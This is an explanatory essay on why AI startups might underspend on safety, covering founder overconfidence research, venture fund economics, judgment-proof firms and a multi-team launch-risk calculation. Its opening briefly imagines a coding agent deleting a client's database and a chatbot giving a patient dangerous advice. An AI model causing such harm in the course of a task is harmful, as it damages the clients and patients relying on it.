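# Founder Overconfidence, Venture Capital Incentives and Safety Spending at AI Startups

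## The claim and the background needed to test it

AI startups are young companies that build products on artificial intelligence models, and sometimes train the models too, with money from outside investors who expect fast growth. Their products can cause harm: a chatbot can give a patient dangerous advice, a coding agent can delete a client's database, and a voice generator can help a fraudster impersonate somebody's daughter. Preventing such harm takes money and time, and young companies are short of both. One explanation of why startups might spend too little on prevention involves their founders, their investors, and the people who bear the losses when something goes wrong.

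The claim is that AI startups spend less on safety than the potential harm would justify, for three reasons. First, founders are unusually confident, so they underestimate the chance that their product will hurt anyone. Second, venture capital funds, which pool outside money and buy shares in many startups, earn most of their profit from a few very large successes, so they favour growth and tolerate failure. Third, a company whose product causes a disaster can go bankrupt and leave the victims with most of the loss.

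Overconfidence, investor incentives and harm that companies don't have to pay for could each exist without the others. A founder with no outside investors can still be overconfident, and a cautious founder may still underspend on safety if victims could never collect damages. Each could also exist without affecting safety, since a founder can be wildly optimistic about sales but realistic about security. There is little direct evidence on AI startups, so any conclusion depends largely on how well findings about other companies apply to them.

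Small AI developers here are startups other than large technology companies and leading AI laboratories. Some are model providers, which train a general AI model. Many more are application developers, which build a product on a model that another company usually owns.

### From founding to sale

In a hypothetical example of an application developer, two engineers rent a model from a provider and use it to build an assistant that answers patients' questions on behalf of medical clinics. They register a company and divide its shares between them. A share is a portion of the company's ownership, and usually carries a vote and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its debts. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they put in but are not responsible for the company's debts.

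The engineers need salaries and computing power before the company has revenue, so the company sells new shares to investors. It does this in rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on, and at each round investors can set conditions or decline to invest. The two sides first agree on what the company is worth without the new money. If investors put $3 million into a company valued at $18.4 million, it is then worth $21.4 million and they own 3/21.4 of it, or about 14%.

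The table shows the company's four rounds, using median amounts and valuations for American deals from the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data firm and the US venture industry's trade association. The medians cover startups of all kinds in the first half of 2026, except the seed valuation, which comes from the first quarter. The percentages are calculated from those medians.

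| Round | Money raised | Valuation before the round | Share sold | Left to founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $3.0 million | $18.4 million | 14% | 86% |
| Series A | $19.4 million | $64.0 million | 23% | 66% |
| Series B | $40.0 million | $188.3 million | 18% | 54% |
| Series C | $74.0 million | $546.0 million | 12% | 48% |

Many companies never reach the lower rows. A company that does has raised about $136 million, and its investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them recover their money before the founders receive anything. If such a company sold for $100 million, the founders could get nothing.

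Investors also gain a say through the board of directors, which one of them normally joins after the first larger funding rounds. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget, and votes on new share sales or a sale of the company. The directors answer to the company and its shareholders, and clinics and patients have no seat on the board.

Between funding rounds, a startup relies on its cash, and its chances of raising more depend largely on growth. PitchBook and NVCA observe that the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies, and that those which raised money at high prices must grow fast or risk a "down round", a share sale at a lower price than the last. This is the judgement of market analysts, who did not examine whether the pressure to grow affects safety budgets.

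Investors get their cash back when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. SpaceX's announced $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding startup then four years old, is close to the best outcome investors can hope for. Most investors wait longer. NVCA (2026) counted 18 American venture-backed companies that went public in the third quarter and 992 worth at least $1 billion each that were still private.

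The wait matters because the fund is investing other people's money. Its limited partners are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, which commit their capital for about ten years. The partnership agreement normally requires the fund's managers to invest in the promised kind of company, report on the holdings, deal openly with conflicts of interest and pay out the proceeds of sales. In their first-quarter edition, PitchBook and NVCA found that the median fund of the past decade had so far paid its investors less than they had put in. Younger funds pull that figure down because they have had little time to sell anything.

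These duties allow a fund to support safety work. Preventing a scandal that would drive the clinics away protects the value of the fund's own stake, so it is ordinary good management. But a manager who pays for precautions that protect only outsiders is spending the limited partners' money for someone else's benefit, and would want the partners' agreement first.

### AI's share of venture money in 2026

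AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that investors put into American startups in the first nine months of 2026, the highest share in NVCA's records, according to the association. The share was 65.4% for all of 2025 and 50.9% for 2024, according to its yearbook (NVCA, 2026). The share is lower worldwide. Crunchbase put it at 64% for the third quarter of 2026, or $102 billion out of $159 billion (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026).

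The label "AI company" is broad in these counts. PitchBook applies it to the payments firm Stripe and the betting exchange Polymarket as well as to OpenAI.

A few companies receive most of the money. In the first half of the year, AI startups received 86% of American venture dollars but made up about 43% of the deals. Rounds of $100 million or more, across all industries, made up 87.5% of the total dollars. Funding was even more concentrated in the first quarter, when five deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, made up 73.2% of everything invested, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Globally, 27 companies each raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter and together received about a third of the funding, according to Crunchbase.

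Startups raising smaller rounds are still getting about as much money as before, although their share of the total has dropped. Rounds under $100 million made up 43.8% of American venture money in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Multiplied by the total for each period, those shares come to roughly $94 billion, $106 billion and, for the six months of 2026, $51 billion. The share fell because the money going into larger rounds grew so much.

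The AI boom has also raised the valuations of small developers. In the first half of 2026, the median AI startup raising a Series A had a pre-money valuation of $83 million, compared with $44 million for other startups. A higher valuation benefits founders when they raise the money, but it also means the company must achieve more to justify a higher price in the next round. This is one reason to think investor pressure for growth might be stronger at AI startups than at others.

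OpenAI and Anthropic dominate these totals, but they are no longer typical startups. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single financing in early 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in the second quarter, more than 20,000 times the median seed round. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected it to list before OpenAI. Its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and it ended its first day of trading valued at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

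Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, according to its notice of the filing (Anthropic, 2026). Its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, an obligation that directors of a typical startup don't have. The two laboratories are useful comparisons because outsiders know far more about their safety work and finances than about those of a twenty-person company. However, findings about them may not apply to a company that small.

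### What safety spending includes

Safety spending on the clinic assistant starts with testing before release. Staff or hired specialists ask the product thousands of questions, including hostile ones, and record where it gives dangerous answers. The next expense is filtering software, which screens what patients type and what the assistant replies, and blocks, for example, a recommended dose above a set limit. A company that trains its own model can also filter the training data. After release, somebody has to monitor how people use the product, look into complaints and withdraw a faulty version quickly. Security spending covers patients' records, the company's own systems and, for a model provider, the model itself, which a thief could copy and strip of its safeguards.

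Most safety spending is on salaries. In a small company, the same person may test the product on Monday and fix the billing page on Tuesday, so the accounts will seldom list safety as a separate expense.

The largest safety expense may be delay, which appears in no budget. If a company has just raised the median Series A of $19.4 million and has to make it last eighteen months, it can spend about $1.1 million a month. Holding back a release for four weeks of extra tests uses up roughly that much, even if the tests themselves cost $50,000.

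Who gets hurt matters as much as how badly. A clinic that buys the assistant can ask questions before signing, demand a refund and switch to another supplier, so the company has a selfish reason to look after it. Outsiders never chose the product and cannot punish the company by leaving. They include the person whose voice a fraudster cloned, the firm whose network an attacker broke into with a coding agent's help and, in the extreme case, the public, if a model helped somebody make a weapon. Patients fall in between, since they use the assistant but the clinic chose it.

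Outsiders can sue over harm if they can trace it to the company and the company can pay. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to cover the harm it might cause. A startup with $19 million in the bank reaches that limit much sooner than a large company, but size does not entirely solve the problem. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's own filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

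### How much would be enough

Nobody can make a product perfectly safe, and trying would use money that could do more good elsewhere. Economists therefore compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. American negligence law has a rough version of this test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

Write *x* for spending on precaution, *p(x)* for the probability of harm at that level of spending, and *H* for the size of the harm in dollars, whoever suffers it. The total cost to society is

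*x + p(x) · H*

Early precautions usually achieve more than later ones, so each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before. The total is at its lowest where

*−p′(x) · H = 1*

Here *p′(x)* is the change in probability from spending one more dollar. Care is sufficient when one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that stops spending while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm is underinvesting in safety.

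Invented figures for the clinic assistant show how the causes could produce that result. In this example, the company would bear 40% of any harm, through refunds, lost contracts and damages it can afford to pay.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Part the company would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with doctors before release | $100,000 | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| Filters and monitoring | $100,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
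| A second outside audit | $100,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 |

The tests and the filters are worth buying, but the audit is not. A company that counts only its own losses buys the tests and skips the filters. If its founders believe the risk is half what it really is, the tests appear to save them $80,000, which is less than the tests cost, so the company buys nothing. Founders who judge the risk accurately could also buy nothing if they thought the tests would delay the launch and cost them another $70,000 in sales.

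If the delay deprives patients of a useful product, society loses too, and that loss belongs in the sum. But if a rival makes the sales instead, most of the startup's loss is the rival's gain. The startup can therefore lose much more from waiting than society does, and investors who want rapid growth widen the gap.

By the same reasoning, a small safety budget proves little by itself. A startup whose product tidies up meeting notes may have little harm to prevent. An application developer may rely on tests and filters that its model provider has already paid for, and repeating them could be wasteful. Some of the best precautions cost almost nothing, such as leaving out a risky feature or requiring a person to approve every deletion. A large budget doesn't prove that a startup's safeguards are adequate either, because the money could go to filters that catch swear words but miss wrong drug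 doses.

Better evidence would be companies passing up cheap precautions against serious harm, or similar companies spending different amounts on safety because their founders, investors or legal exposure differ. Comparing similar companies matters because a startup can underspend on safety for other reasons. It might skip safety tests because a competitor is about to launch or because nobody on staff knows how to run them, and replacing its founders or investors would then change very little.

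## Founder overconfidence and whether it reaches safety decisions

In the clinic assistant example, founders who believed the risk was half its true size skipped tests that would have paid for themselves. For real founders to make this mistake, they must be overconfident, and their overconfidence must extend to the chance that their product hurts somebody. Researchers have studied founders' confidence for nearly forty years, mostly by asking about sales and survival. The few studies that connect confidence with safety are about chief executives, mostly of large companies.

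### Three kinds of overconfidence

In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking oneself better than one is. The clinic assistant's founders overestimate if they expect one dangerous answer in 10,000 and the product gives one in 2,000. Overplacement means thinking oneself better than others. The founders overplace if they wrongly believe their assistant is safer than most, even if they know how often such assistants go wrong. Overprecision means being more certain than the evidence allows. When overprecise founders give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true error rate, the true rate falls outside them more than 10% of the time.

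Each error could lead to a different safety mistake. Overestimation makes every precaution look less valuable because there seems to be less harm to prevent. Overplacement lets founders dismiss a rival's accident as irrelevant to them. Overprecision is a particular threat to testing, since a test is worth paying for only if the result might be surprising.

A founder can be overconfident about their own skill and too modest about how it compares with other people's, or the reverse. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, describe a robust finding that people overestimate their skill at hard tasks and underestimate it at easy ones. Comparisons with other people go the opposite way. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, explain that this happens because people know less about others' performance than about their own. On an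 easy quiz, people guess their own score too low and others' scores lower still, so they think they are above average. On a hard quiz, they guess their own score too high and others' scores higher still, so they think they are below average.

### What founders believe about their chances

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports the best-known figures, from a study of 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these owners, 81% gave themselves at least a 70% chance of success, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs at least a 70% chance. The researchers had expected cautious optimism because they knew how many new businesses close.

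The gap between 81% and 39% suggests overplacement, but these figures reflect opinions and cannot show which owners were wrong. An owner who had signed a large customer could reasonably claim a 90% chance of success. The owners had also already committed themselves, which gave them a reason to sound sure.

Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007) compared surveys from 18 countries. According to *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions* (Chwolka and Raith, 2022), they found that people who were confident in their abilities were more likely to start businesses, and that higher confidence went with lower chances of business survival. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but a country where opening a business is cheap and easy might also have many confident founders and many closures without anyone misjudging anything.

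Laboratory experiments can rule out some of these alternatives. In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of them. Higher-ranked entrants earned more, and those beyond the market's capacity lost money. The experimenters ranked players at random in some rounds and by their scores on a skill test in others. Before choosing, players knew which method applied but not how they would rank.

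In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, more players entered the market when skill, rather than chance, decided their ranking. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, entrants as a group made a profit in 77% of the random rounds and 40% of the skill rounds. Their average combined result was a gain of $16.87 in the random rounds and a loss of $1.56 in the skill rounds. Most players had predicted the number of entrants without bias, so they seem to have known the market would be crowded and expected to beat the others. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes Camerer and Lovallo's explanation, "reference group neglect", in which people who volunteer for a contest of skill forget that their opponents volunteered for the same reason. Founders of a medical AI company could make this mistake by comparing themselves with the average programmer when their rivals are other founders who also know medicine.

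Cain and colleagues tested whether people enter competitions because they overrate their skill or because they overrate how it compares with others'. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a difficult one, each with ten questions, then asked them to choose which to compete on. One quiz had a $90 prize and the other $45, and entrants who ranked higher received more tickets in a draw for the prize.

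On average, people underestimated their scores on the easy quiz (they scored 6.96 and guessed 5.86) and overestimated them on the difficult one (3.61 and 4.60). Yet 107 of the 160 chose to enter the easy contest, even though they expected it to be the more popular. If overestimation drove entry, most should have chosen the difficult one. The size of the prize made almost no difference. Those who entered the easy contest could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those in the difficult one, and 74 of the 107 would have done better by switching.

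Overplacement, or rating oneself above others, was the kind of overconfidence most closely related to market entry. If this holds outside the laboratory, crowding should be worst in markets that look easy, and building an assistant on a rented model looks easier than training a model. Fewer people enter difficult markets, but Cain and colleagues expect those who do to be the minority who rate themselves above the competition, sometimes correctly.

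*Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* provides the most detailed evidence from working businesses. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed nearly 1,000 Utah firms for 13 months and compared the owners' forecasts with their results. Owners in the control group overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which compounds to about 80% over a year. The ranges they were 80% sure of were also 21 percentage points too narrow. Among firms at least seven years old, the median monthly overestimate was still 4%.

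Yang and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which large firms did not overestimate on average, although finance chiefs at major corporations gave ranges about as overprecise as those in Utah. Owners of small firms therefore differ from large firms more in their optimism about sales than in their certainty.

The Utah researchers also tried to reduce the bias. They showed one group of owners their past forecasting errors every month, which did not help. Owners in the control group tended to remember their past errors as close to zero. Those who saw the real figures could not, and the owners who stayed most optimistic blamed outside events for the shortfall. A second group wrote down theories about their business and then tested them. Owners who put more effort into testing overestimated less, but those who put more effort into theorising became less certain and more optimistic.

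These were ordinary small firms, with a median of two employees besides the founder, and probably few resembled a venture-backed AI startup. The owners' failure to learn is still relevant to safety. They saw their sales figures every month, yet their forecasts stayed too high. An AI developer may go years without a serious accident, so its founders get far less feedback on safety than these owners got on sales.

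### Objections to the overconfident founder

Hogarth and Karelaia show that many new businesses would fail even if founders as a group were not overconfident. Suppose 100 people consider starting a company like the clinic assistant's, and 20 of them have the skill to succeed. They judge their own skill imperfectly, so 20 expect to succeed and start companies, but only ten of those have the skill. The other ten skilled people stay out. The group is not overconfident, because the number who expect to succeed equals the number who could, yet half the companies fail. If the group were underconfident and only 12 people started companies, perhaps five would still fail.

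Researchers can see people who mistakenly start a company, because they become failed founders, but they miss people who mistakenly decide against it, who keep ordinary jobs and never appear in the statistics. A high failure rate therefore shows that people judge their prospects imperfectly, but it is weak evidence on whether they tend to be too optimistic.

Hogarth and Karelaia apply the same reasoning to Camerer and Lovallo's experiment. Nobody has reason to expect to do well in a random ranking, but some players have reason to expect it in a ranking by skill, so more should enter when skill decides the ranking, even if nobody is overconfident. This explains the extra entry but not the average loss, because players who allowed properly for their own errors should at least break even as a group. The loss was small, though, so the overconfidence it suggests may also be small.

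Chwolka and Raith call the overconfident entrepreneur "more or less a popular myth". They argue that researchers usually see what founders do but not what they know, so a business that looks unwise given the average failure rate may be sensible for somebody who has already talked to customers. Their simple model of the decision to start a business reproduces the apparently overoptimistic behaviour of a real sample of entrepreneurs without assuming any bias. Adding overconfidence to the model can make people more likely to start a business, make them less likely to, or have no effect.

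They also warn that a higher rate of founding companies among overconfident people does not mean that most founders are overconfident. If 10% of people are overconfident, and 20% of them start companies compared with 5% of everyone else, overconfident people are four times as likely to become founders. They would still make up only 31% of founders, because everyone else outnumbers them nine to one.

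Some founders may know the odds and accept them. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviewed three explanations for why people start companies that will probably disappoint them: a taste for risk, overconfidence, and the pleasure of running one's own business. It found no conclusive evidence for any of them. The evidence on risk was mixed. Norwegians who put more of their wealth into shares were more likely to found firms, but 700 business heads in China and 200 other people made similar choices when researchers offered them the same safe and risky payments.

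Whether founders are overconfident or simply like to gamble matters for safety. Better information about a hazard might change an overconfident founder's mind, but a founder who already knows the odds and likes to gamble would carry on. A founder who is willing to risk their own savings also may not be willing to risk other people's health.

One result in the same review is closer to a safety decision because it concerns people who received a professional warning. A Canadian centre gave paid advice to 820 inventors. Of those it told to stop, almost a third kept spending money on their inventions and half kept spending time on them, but they later gained little or nothing from it. Overconfidence or attachment to the project could explain this.

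If founders are more confident than other people, it may be because confident people choose to become founders or because running a company makes people confident. Neither explanation shows that confidence changes founders' later decisions. To test that, a researcher would need to alter founders' confidence and see what else changes. The Utah experiment did this to some extent for business results. Among owners who wanted profit and growth, the testing programme raised profits. Yang and colleagues also calculated that the median owner expected an extra hour of work to be worth $3, but that it cost the owner $70 after correcting for overoptimism and the value of the owner's time. These results suggest that overconfidence can affect how owners run their firms, but nobody measured the precautions they took.

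*Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 62 studies and found that the three kinds of overconfidence have different effects at different phases of building a business. The kind that leads people to start companies may therefore not lead them to skip tests.

### From sales forecasts to safety decisions

Founders could misjudge hazards about as much as they misjudge sales, and they might still make the same safety decisions. In the earlier example, tests costing $100,000 prevented $160,000 of expected losses. If the founders underestimated those losses by 5%, they would expect to save $152,000 and would still buy the tests. They would skip the tests only if they underestimated the losses by more than 37.5%.

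Optimism about sales could lead founders to skip safety tests even when they judge the hazard correctly. Suppose the tests cost $100,000 and delay the launch, which costs the company another $40,000 in lost sales. The tests are worth buying because they save $160,000. But founders who overestimate the lost sales by 80% put the cost of the delay at $72,000 and the total at $172,000, so they launch without testing. Optimism may also make founders more careful, because those who expect to own a very valuable company have more to lose from a scandal.

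Studies of chief executives have produced conflicting results. In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. They attributed the difference to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The difference was larger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where staff turnover was high, and smaller where unions and corporate governance were strong.

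In *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) studied American companies from 1992 to 2015 and found fewer accidents at those with more confident chief executives. In an average year, nearly 22% of the companies had an industrial accident. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's confidence, a typical difference between executives, was associated with an accident rate 2.1 percentage points lower. The difference was 14 points at companies short of cash and 19 points at those that found it hard to borrow.

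One explanation for the safety advantage of overconfident executives is that they spend more on research and equipment, and newer machines happen to be safer. The supporting evidence is that this advantage shrank after a 2002 American law strengthened the oversight of company boards and so restrained such spending.

Both findings could be correct, because injury rates and industrial accidents are different measures, and a company can have modern machines and exhausted staff. The explanation by Chen and colleagues seems easier to apply to an AI startup, where a few founders make most of the decisions, the hours are often long, and there is rarely a union. The explanation based on equipment is less convincing for software. A new version of a coding agent usually does more than the old one, so it can fail in new ways, although switching to a provider's latest model may also bring better safeguards.

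The way researchers identify overconfident executives also has problems. Banerjee and colleagues use stock options, which give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives already have much of their wealth tied up in the company, so a cautious one would cash in profitable options as soon as the rules allow. Holding on to them suggests a very high opinion of the company's future. But Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared this measure with detailed personality assessments and found that it also picks out executives of lower ability. Lower ability could therefore explain some of the apparent effects of confidence. The measure is also little use for studying founders of private startups, who often have no easy way to sell their shares.

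Evidence on harm to people outside the company is thinner. UQ Business School's *In extreme sports and in business, overestimating one's own ability* describes research, also based on options, on 2,138 listed American firms with 3,478 chief executives. The more confident the chief executive, the less the firm invested in social responsibility, a category that covers the environment, human rights, charity and workforce diversity. Because the category is so broad, a company could invest less in it by cutting charitable giving while keeping all its safety engineers.

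Product recalls are an imperfect measure of harm to customers because they also depend on a company's willingness to admit a fault. *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021) reports on 25 years of recalls at listed companies. Chief executives who had recently taken over announced more recalls, and the researchers believe this is because they could blame their predecessors. A founder who runs the company has no predecessor to blame and might therefore be slower to withdraw a faulty product.

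In a separate paper on class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misconduct or misleading statements, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to be sued, though better governance reduced the difference. After a suit, the overconfident chief executives appeared to become more careful. By contrast, INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* describes such executives as prone to repeating mistakes. If lawsuits do change behaviour where the monthly reminders in Utah failed, it may be because lawsuits are expensive and hard to explain away.

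Traits other than confidence could also affect safety decisions. Researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) found about 24% fewer workplace injuries at firms whose chief executives had lived through severe disasters as children. Risk aversion did not explain the difference, and the researchers suggest that early hardship made the executives more concerned for other people. If so, an overconfident founder could still take great care of the staff, and a founder could neglect a hazard despite judging it accurately.

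Company size probably changes how much these traits matter. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* describes Canadian research on 54 organisations, with data from 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers. The research found that chief executives affected injuries mostly through the people below them. In a twelve-person startup, the founder may write the code, decide how long to test it and set the launch date, with nobody in between to correct a mistake.

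None of these safety studies looks specifically at startups or AI founders. They make it plausible that a leader's confidence affects safety, but their findings conflict on whether it improves or worsens safety, and they mostly measure harm to employees. The patients and fraud victims whom an AI product might hurt are in a weaker position than employees, who can complain to a manager or resign.

### Ten teams and one risk

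A group can make overconfident decisions even when its members' risk estimates are correct on average. Suppose ten teams each build a similar AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. They estimate the risk separately, and their estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 9%. The benefits justify launching only if the risk is below 3%, so each team launches if its own estimate is below that level. Since the true risk is 5%, no team should launch, but the teams with the lowest estimates do.

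A quarter of the range from 1% to 9% lies below 3%, so each team has a 25% chance of launching and a 75% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The chance that at least one launches is therefore

*1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%*

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of teams and adds the lowest estimate that one would expect to find among them.

| Teams | Chance that at least one launches | Lowest estimate, on average |
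|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 58% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 76% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 94% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 1.4% |

The last column illustrates the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Here, the team most eager to launch is the one that most underestimated the danger. The teams that launch estimate the risk at 2% on average, less than half the true figure. An outsider who met only those teams would conclude that AI founders are overconfident, even though the ten teams together had no bias. The failed founders in Hogarth and Karelaia's work looked overconfident for the same reason.

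The middle column illustrates the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016. When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, adding members makes a harmful mistake more likely, even if they all mean well. The curse applies best to harm that a single company can inflict on the public. If nine developers refuse to release a model that could help somebody make a weapon and the tenth releases it, the caution of the nine has achieved very little. The curse applies less well to the clinic assistant, because nine careful companies still protect their own patients.

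The 94% depends on the teams making independent errors. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to launch or hold back together, and the chance of a launch would fall towards 25%. Teams that understood the problem could also bring the chance down to 25% by setting a stricter limit, with each of the ten launching only if its own estimate was below about 1.2%. If they instead averaged their estimates and launched only if the average was below 3%, the chance of a launch would be about 1 in 400. This wouldn't require replacing the founders with humbler people, but the teams would have to share their findings with competitors.

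Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies both ideas to AI. He argues that the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates their risks. Companies can learn from frequent small accidents, but rare catastrophes give them little chance to correct their estimates. His example of the unilateralist's curse is an idealistic founder who believes the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values is solved, brushes off the few outsiders who know about the work, and releases the system.

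Trout also argues that the industry relies heavily on intuition to manage risk because it is young and has had no major accident. He says people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero and to neglect dangers if they can't recall a vivid example. He describes technology founders as optimistic, overconfident and fond of risk, partly because of how investors finance them. He concludes that compulsory insurance could improve decisions, since overconfident companies buy too little cover when they have the choice.

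The claims about founders are the weakest part of Trout's argument. They rest on research into entrepreneurs in general, including the review by Åstebro and colleagues, which called the evidence on risk-taking "quite mixed and inconclusive". His points about rare accidents and the winner's curse are stronger, because they don't require founders to have unusual personalities. Both apply most directly to the leading laboratories he writes about. A small application developer may have accidents more often and could learn from them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance for AI, although he states that it did not fund the research.

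### Founders who call their own technology dangerous

Some of the most prominent AI founders do not seem to underestimate the hazard. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then continued to build more powerful systems.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of private belief, since a warning can also attract attention or influence regulation. But if the founders meant what they said, they were not optimistic about the technology. They may expect somebody to build it anyway and think the world will be safer if they get there first. That reasoning requires a founder to believe that their own company will be more careful than whichever rival would take its place, and overplacement could mislead them about this.

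Each founder could sincerely believe this. If the founders of ten laboratories all think theirs is among the five most careful, at least five of them are wrong. Reference group neglect would make the mistake easier to make, since a founder who left a large company over its attitude to safety may forget that rivals hired people with the same worries. Cain and colleagues' findings also fit, because overplacement predicted who entered a contest in their experiments better than overestimation did. But quiz players competing for $90 are very different from the head of an AI laboratory, and nobody has measured this kind of overplacement among AI founders.

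Founders' overconfidence in their own teams might not reduce safety spending. A founder who fears the technology but trusts their team to handle it could fund a large safety department and still release a system that a less confident founder would hold back. The harm would then come from the decision to build or launch the system rather than from low safety spending.

A frightened founder might also carry on because the expected benefits seem worth the danger, or because they believe stopping alone would change nothing while competitors continue. Researchers could partly separate these explanations from overconfidence by asking founders to rank their company's safeguards against those of named rivals, then comparing the answers with independent testers' rankings. Founders who overplace would rank their company higher than the testers did. Founders who felt trapped by competition might rank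 their safeguards accurately and launch anyway.

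## How venture funds earn their money and what that rewards

Founders who judge a hazard correctly may still have to persuade their investors that preventing it is worth the cost. How the investors respond depends partly on how a venture fund makes its profit and how much of that profit goes to its managers.

### Fees, profits and the size of a win

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes the two ways fund managers usually earn money. They collect an annual fee, typically 2% of the money the limited partners have committed, and they keep about 20% of the fund's profits, a share known as carried interest. If the fund loses money, they receive no carried interest, but they don't have to cover any of the loss.

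If a $100 million fund charges a 2% fee every year of its ten-year life, the fees total $20 million and leave $80 million to invest. The table shows how much each party receives when the fund sells its shares.

| Proceeds | Profit above $100 million | Managers' 20% | Limited partners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | none | none | $60 million |
| $100 million | none | none | $100 million |
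| $200 million | $100 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| $350 million | $250 million | $50 million | $300 million |

People in the industry often consider a fund exemplary if it returns at least three times what its limited partners put in, according to *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance*, a report by Carta, which keeps financial records for startups and funds. To do that, this fund must turn $80 million of investments into $350 million.

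Small successes contribute little to that total. Suppose the fund buys 14% of the clinic assistant company for $3 million, the median seed deal, and invests nothing more. New shares sold in later rounds reduce its stake to about 8% by the end of Series C. The company would have to sell for about $1.3 billion for this stake alone to return the fund's original $100 million.

Carried interest can also make a bad gamble attractive to the managers. Near the end of the fund's life, they might have to choose between selling everything for $100 million and waiting, with an even chance of $180 million or nothing. Waiting brings in only $90 million on average, so the limited partners would do better if the managers sold. But the managers earn no carried interest from the sale, while waiting gives them an even chance of $16 million. They do have a reason to hold back, because managers who lose their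 investors' money this way will struggle to raise another fund.

### A few companies produce most of the profit

William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2014 that more than half of American venture investments had lost money. About 6% had returned more than five times their cost, and these produced roughly half of the total return. Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large investor in venture funds showing that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds in that data lost money on more investments than other funds did, but their best investment typically returned about seventy times its cost.

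Newer data on whole companies show the same pattern. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) followed about 96,000 American startups founded between 1987 and 2021. Of those that had been sold, gone public or shut down, 59% ended up worth nothing, and the researchers think the true share is higher because failures often go unreported. Among the companies with a known positive price, the median was $44 million and the average was $258 million. The top 1% accounted for 40% of the total value.

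Broughman and Wansley give the example of a fund that backs twenty startups, of which nineteen fail and one returns sixty times its cost. If the $100 million fund put $4 million into each, the winner would bring in $240 million, and the limited partners would receive $212 million after carried interest. Rescuing five of the failures, so that each returned its $4 million, would add $20 million. Making the winner worth 10% more would add $24 million. The managers therefore have good reason to spend their time on companies that might become enormous.

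These incentives can lead venture investors to sell a company with modest prospects, as a Delaware court case shows. Trados, a software company, sold itself for $60 million. Three executives received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the venture investors took the rest, and common shareholders got nothing. The judge found that the investors' representatives on the board wanted to sell partly so that they could spend their time on companies with more potential. An investor who has lost interest in a company's growth is unlikely to care much about its safety tests, even if thousands of people still use its product.

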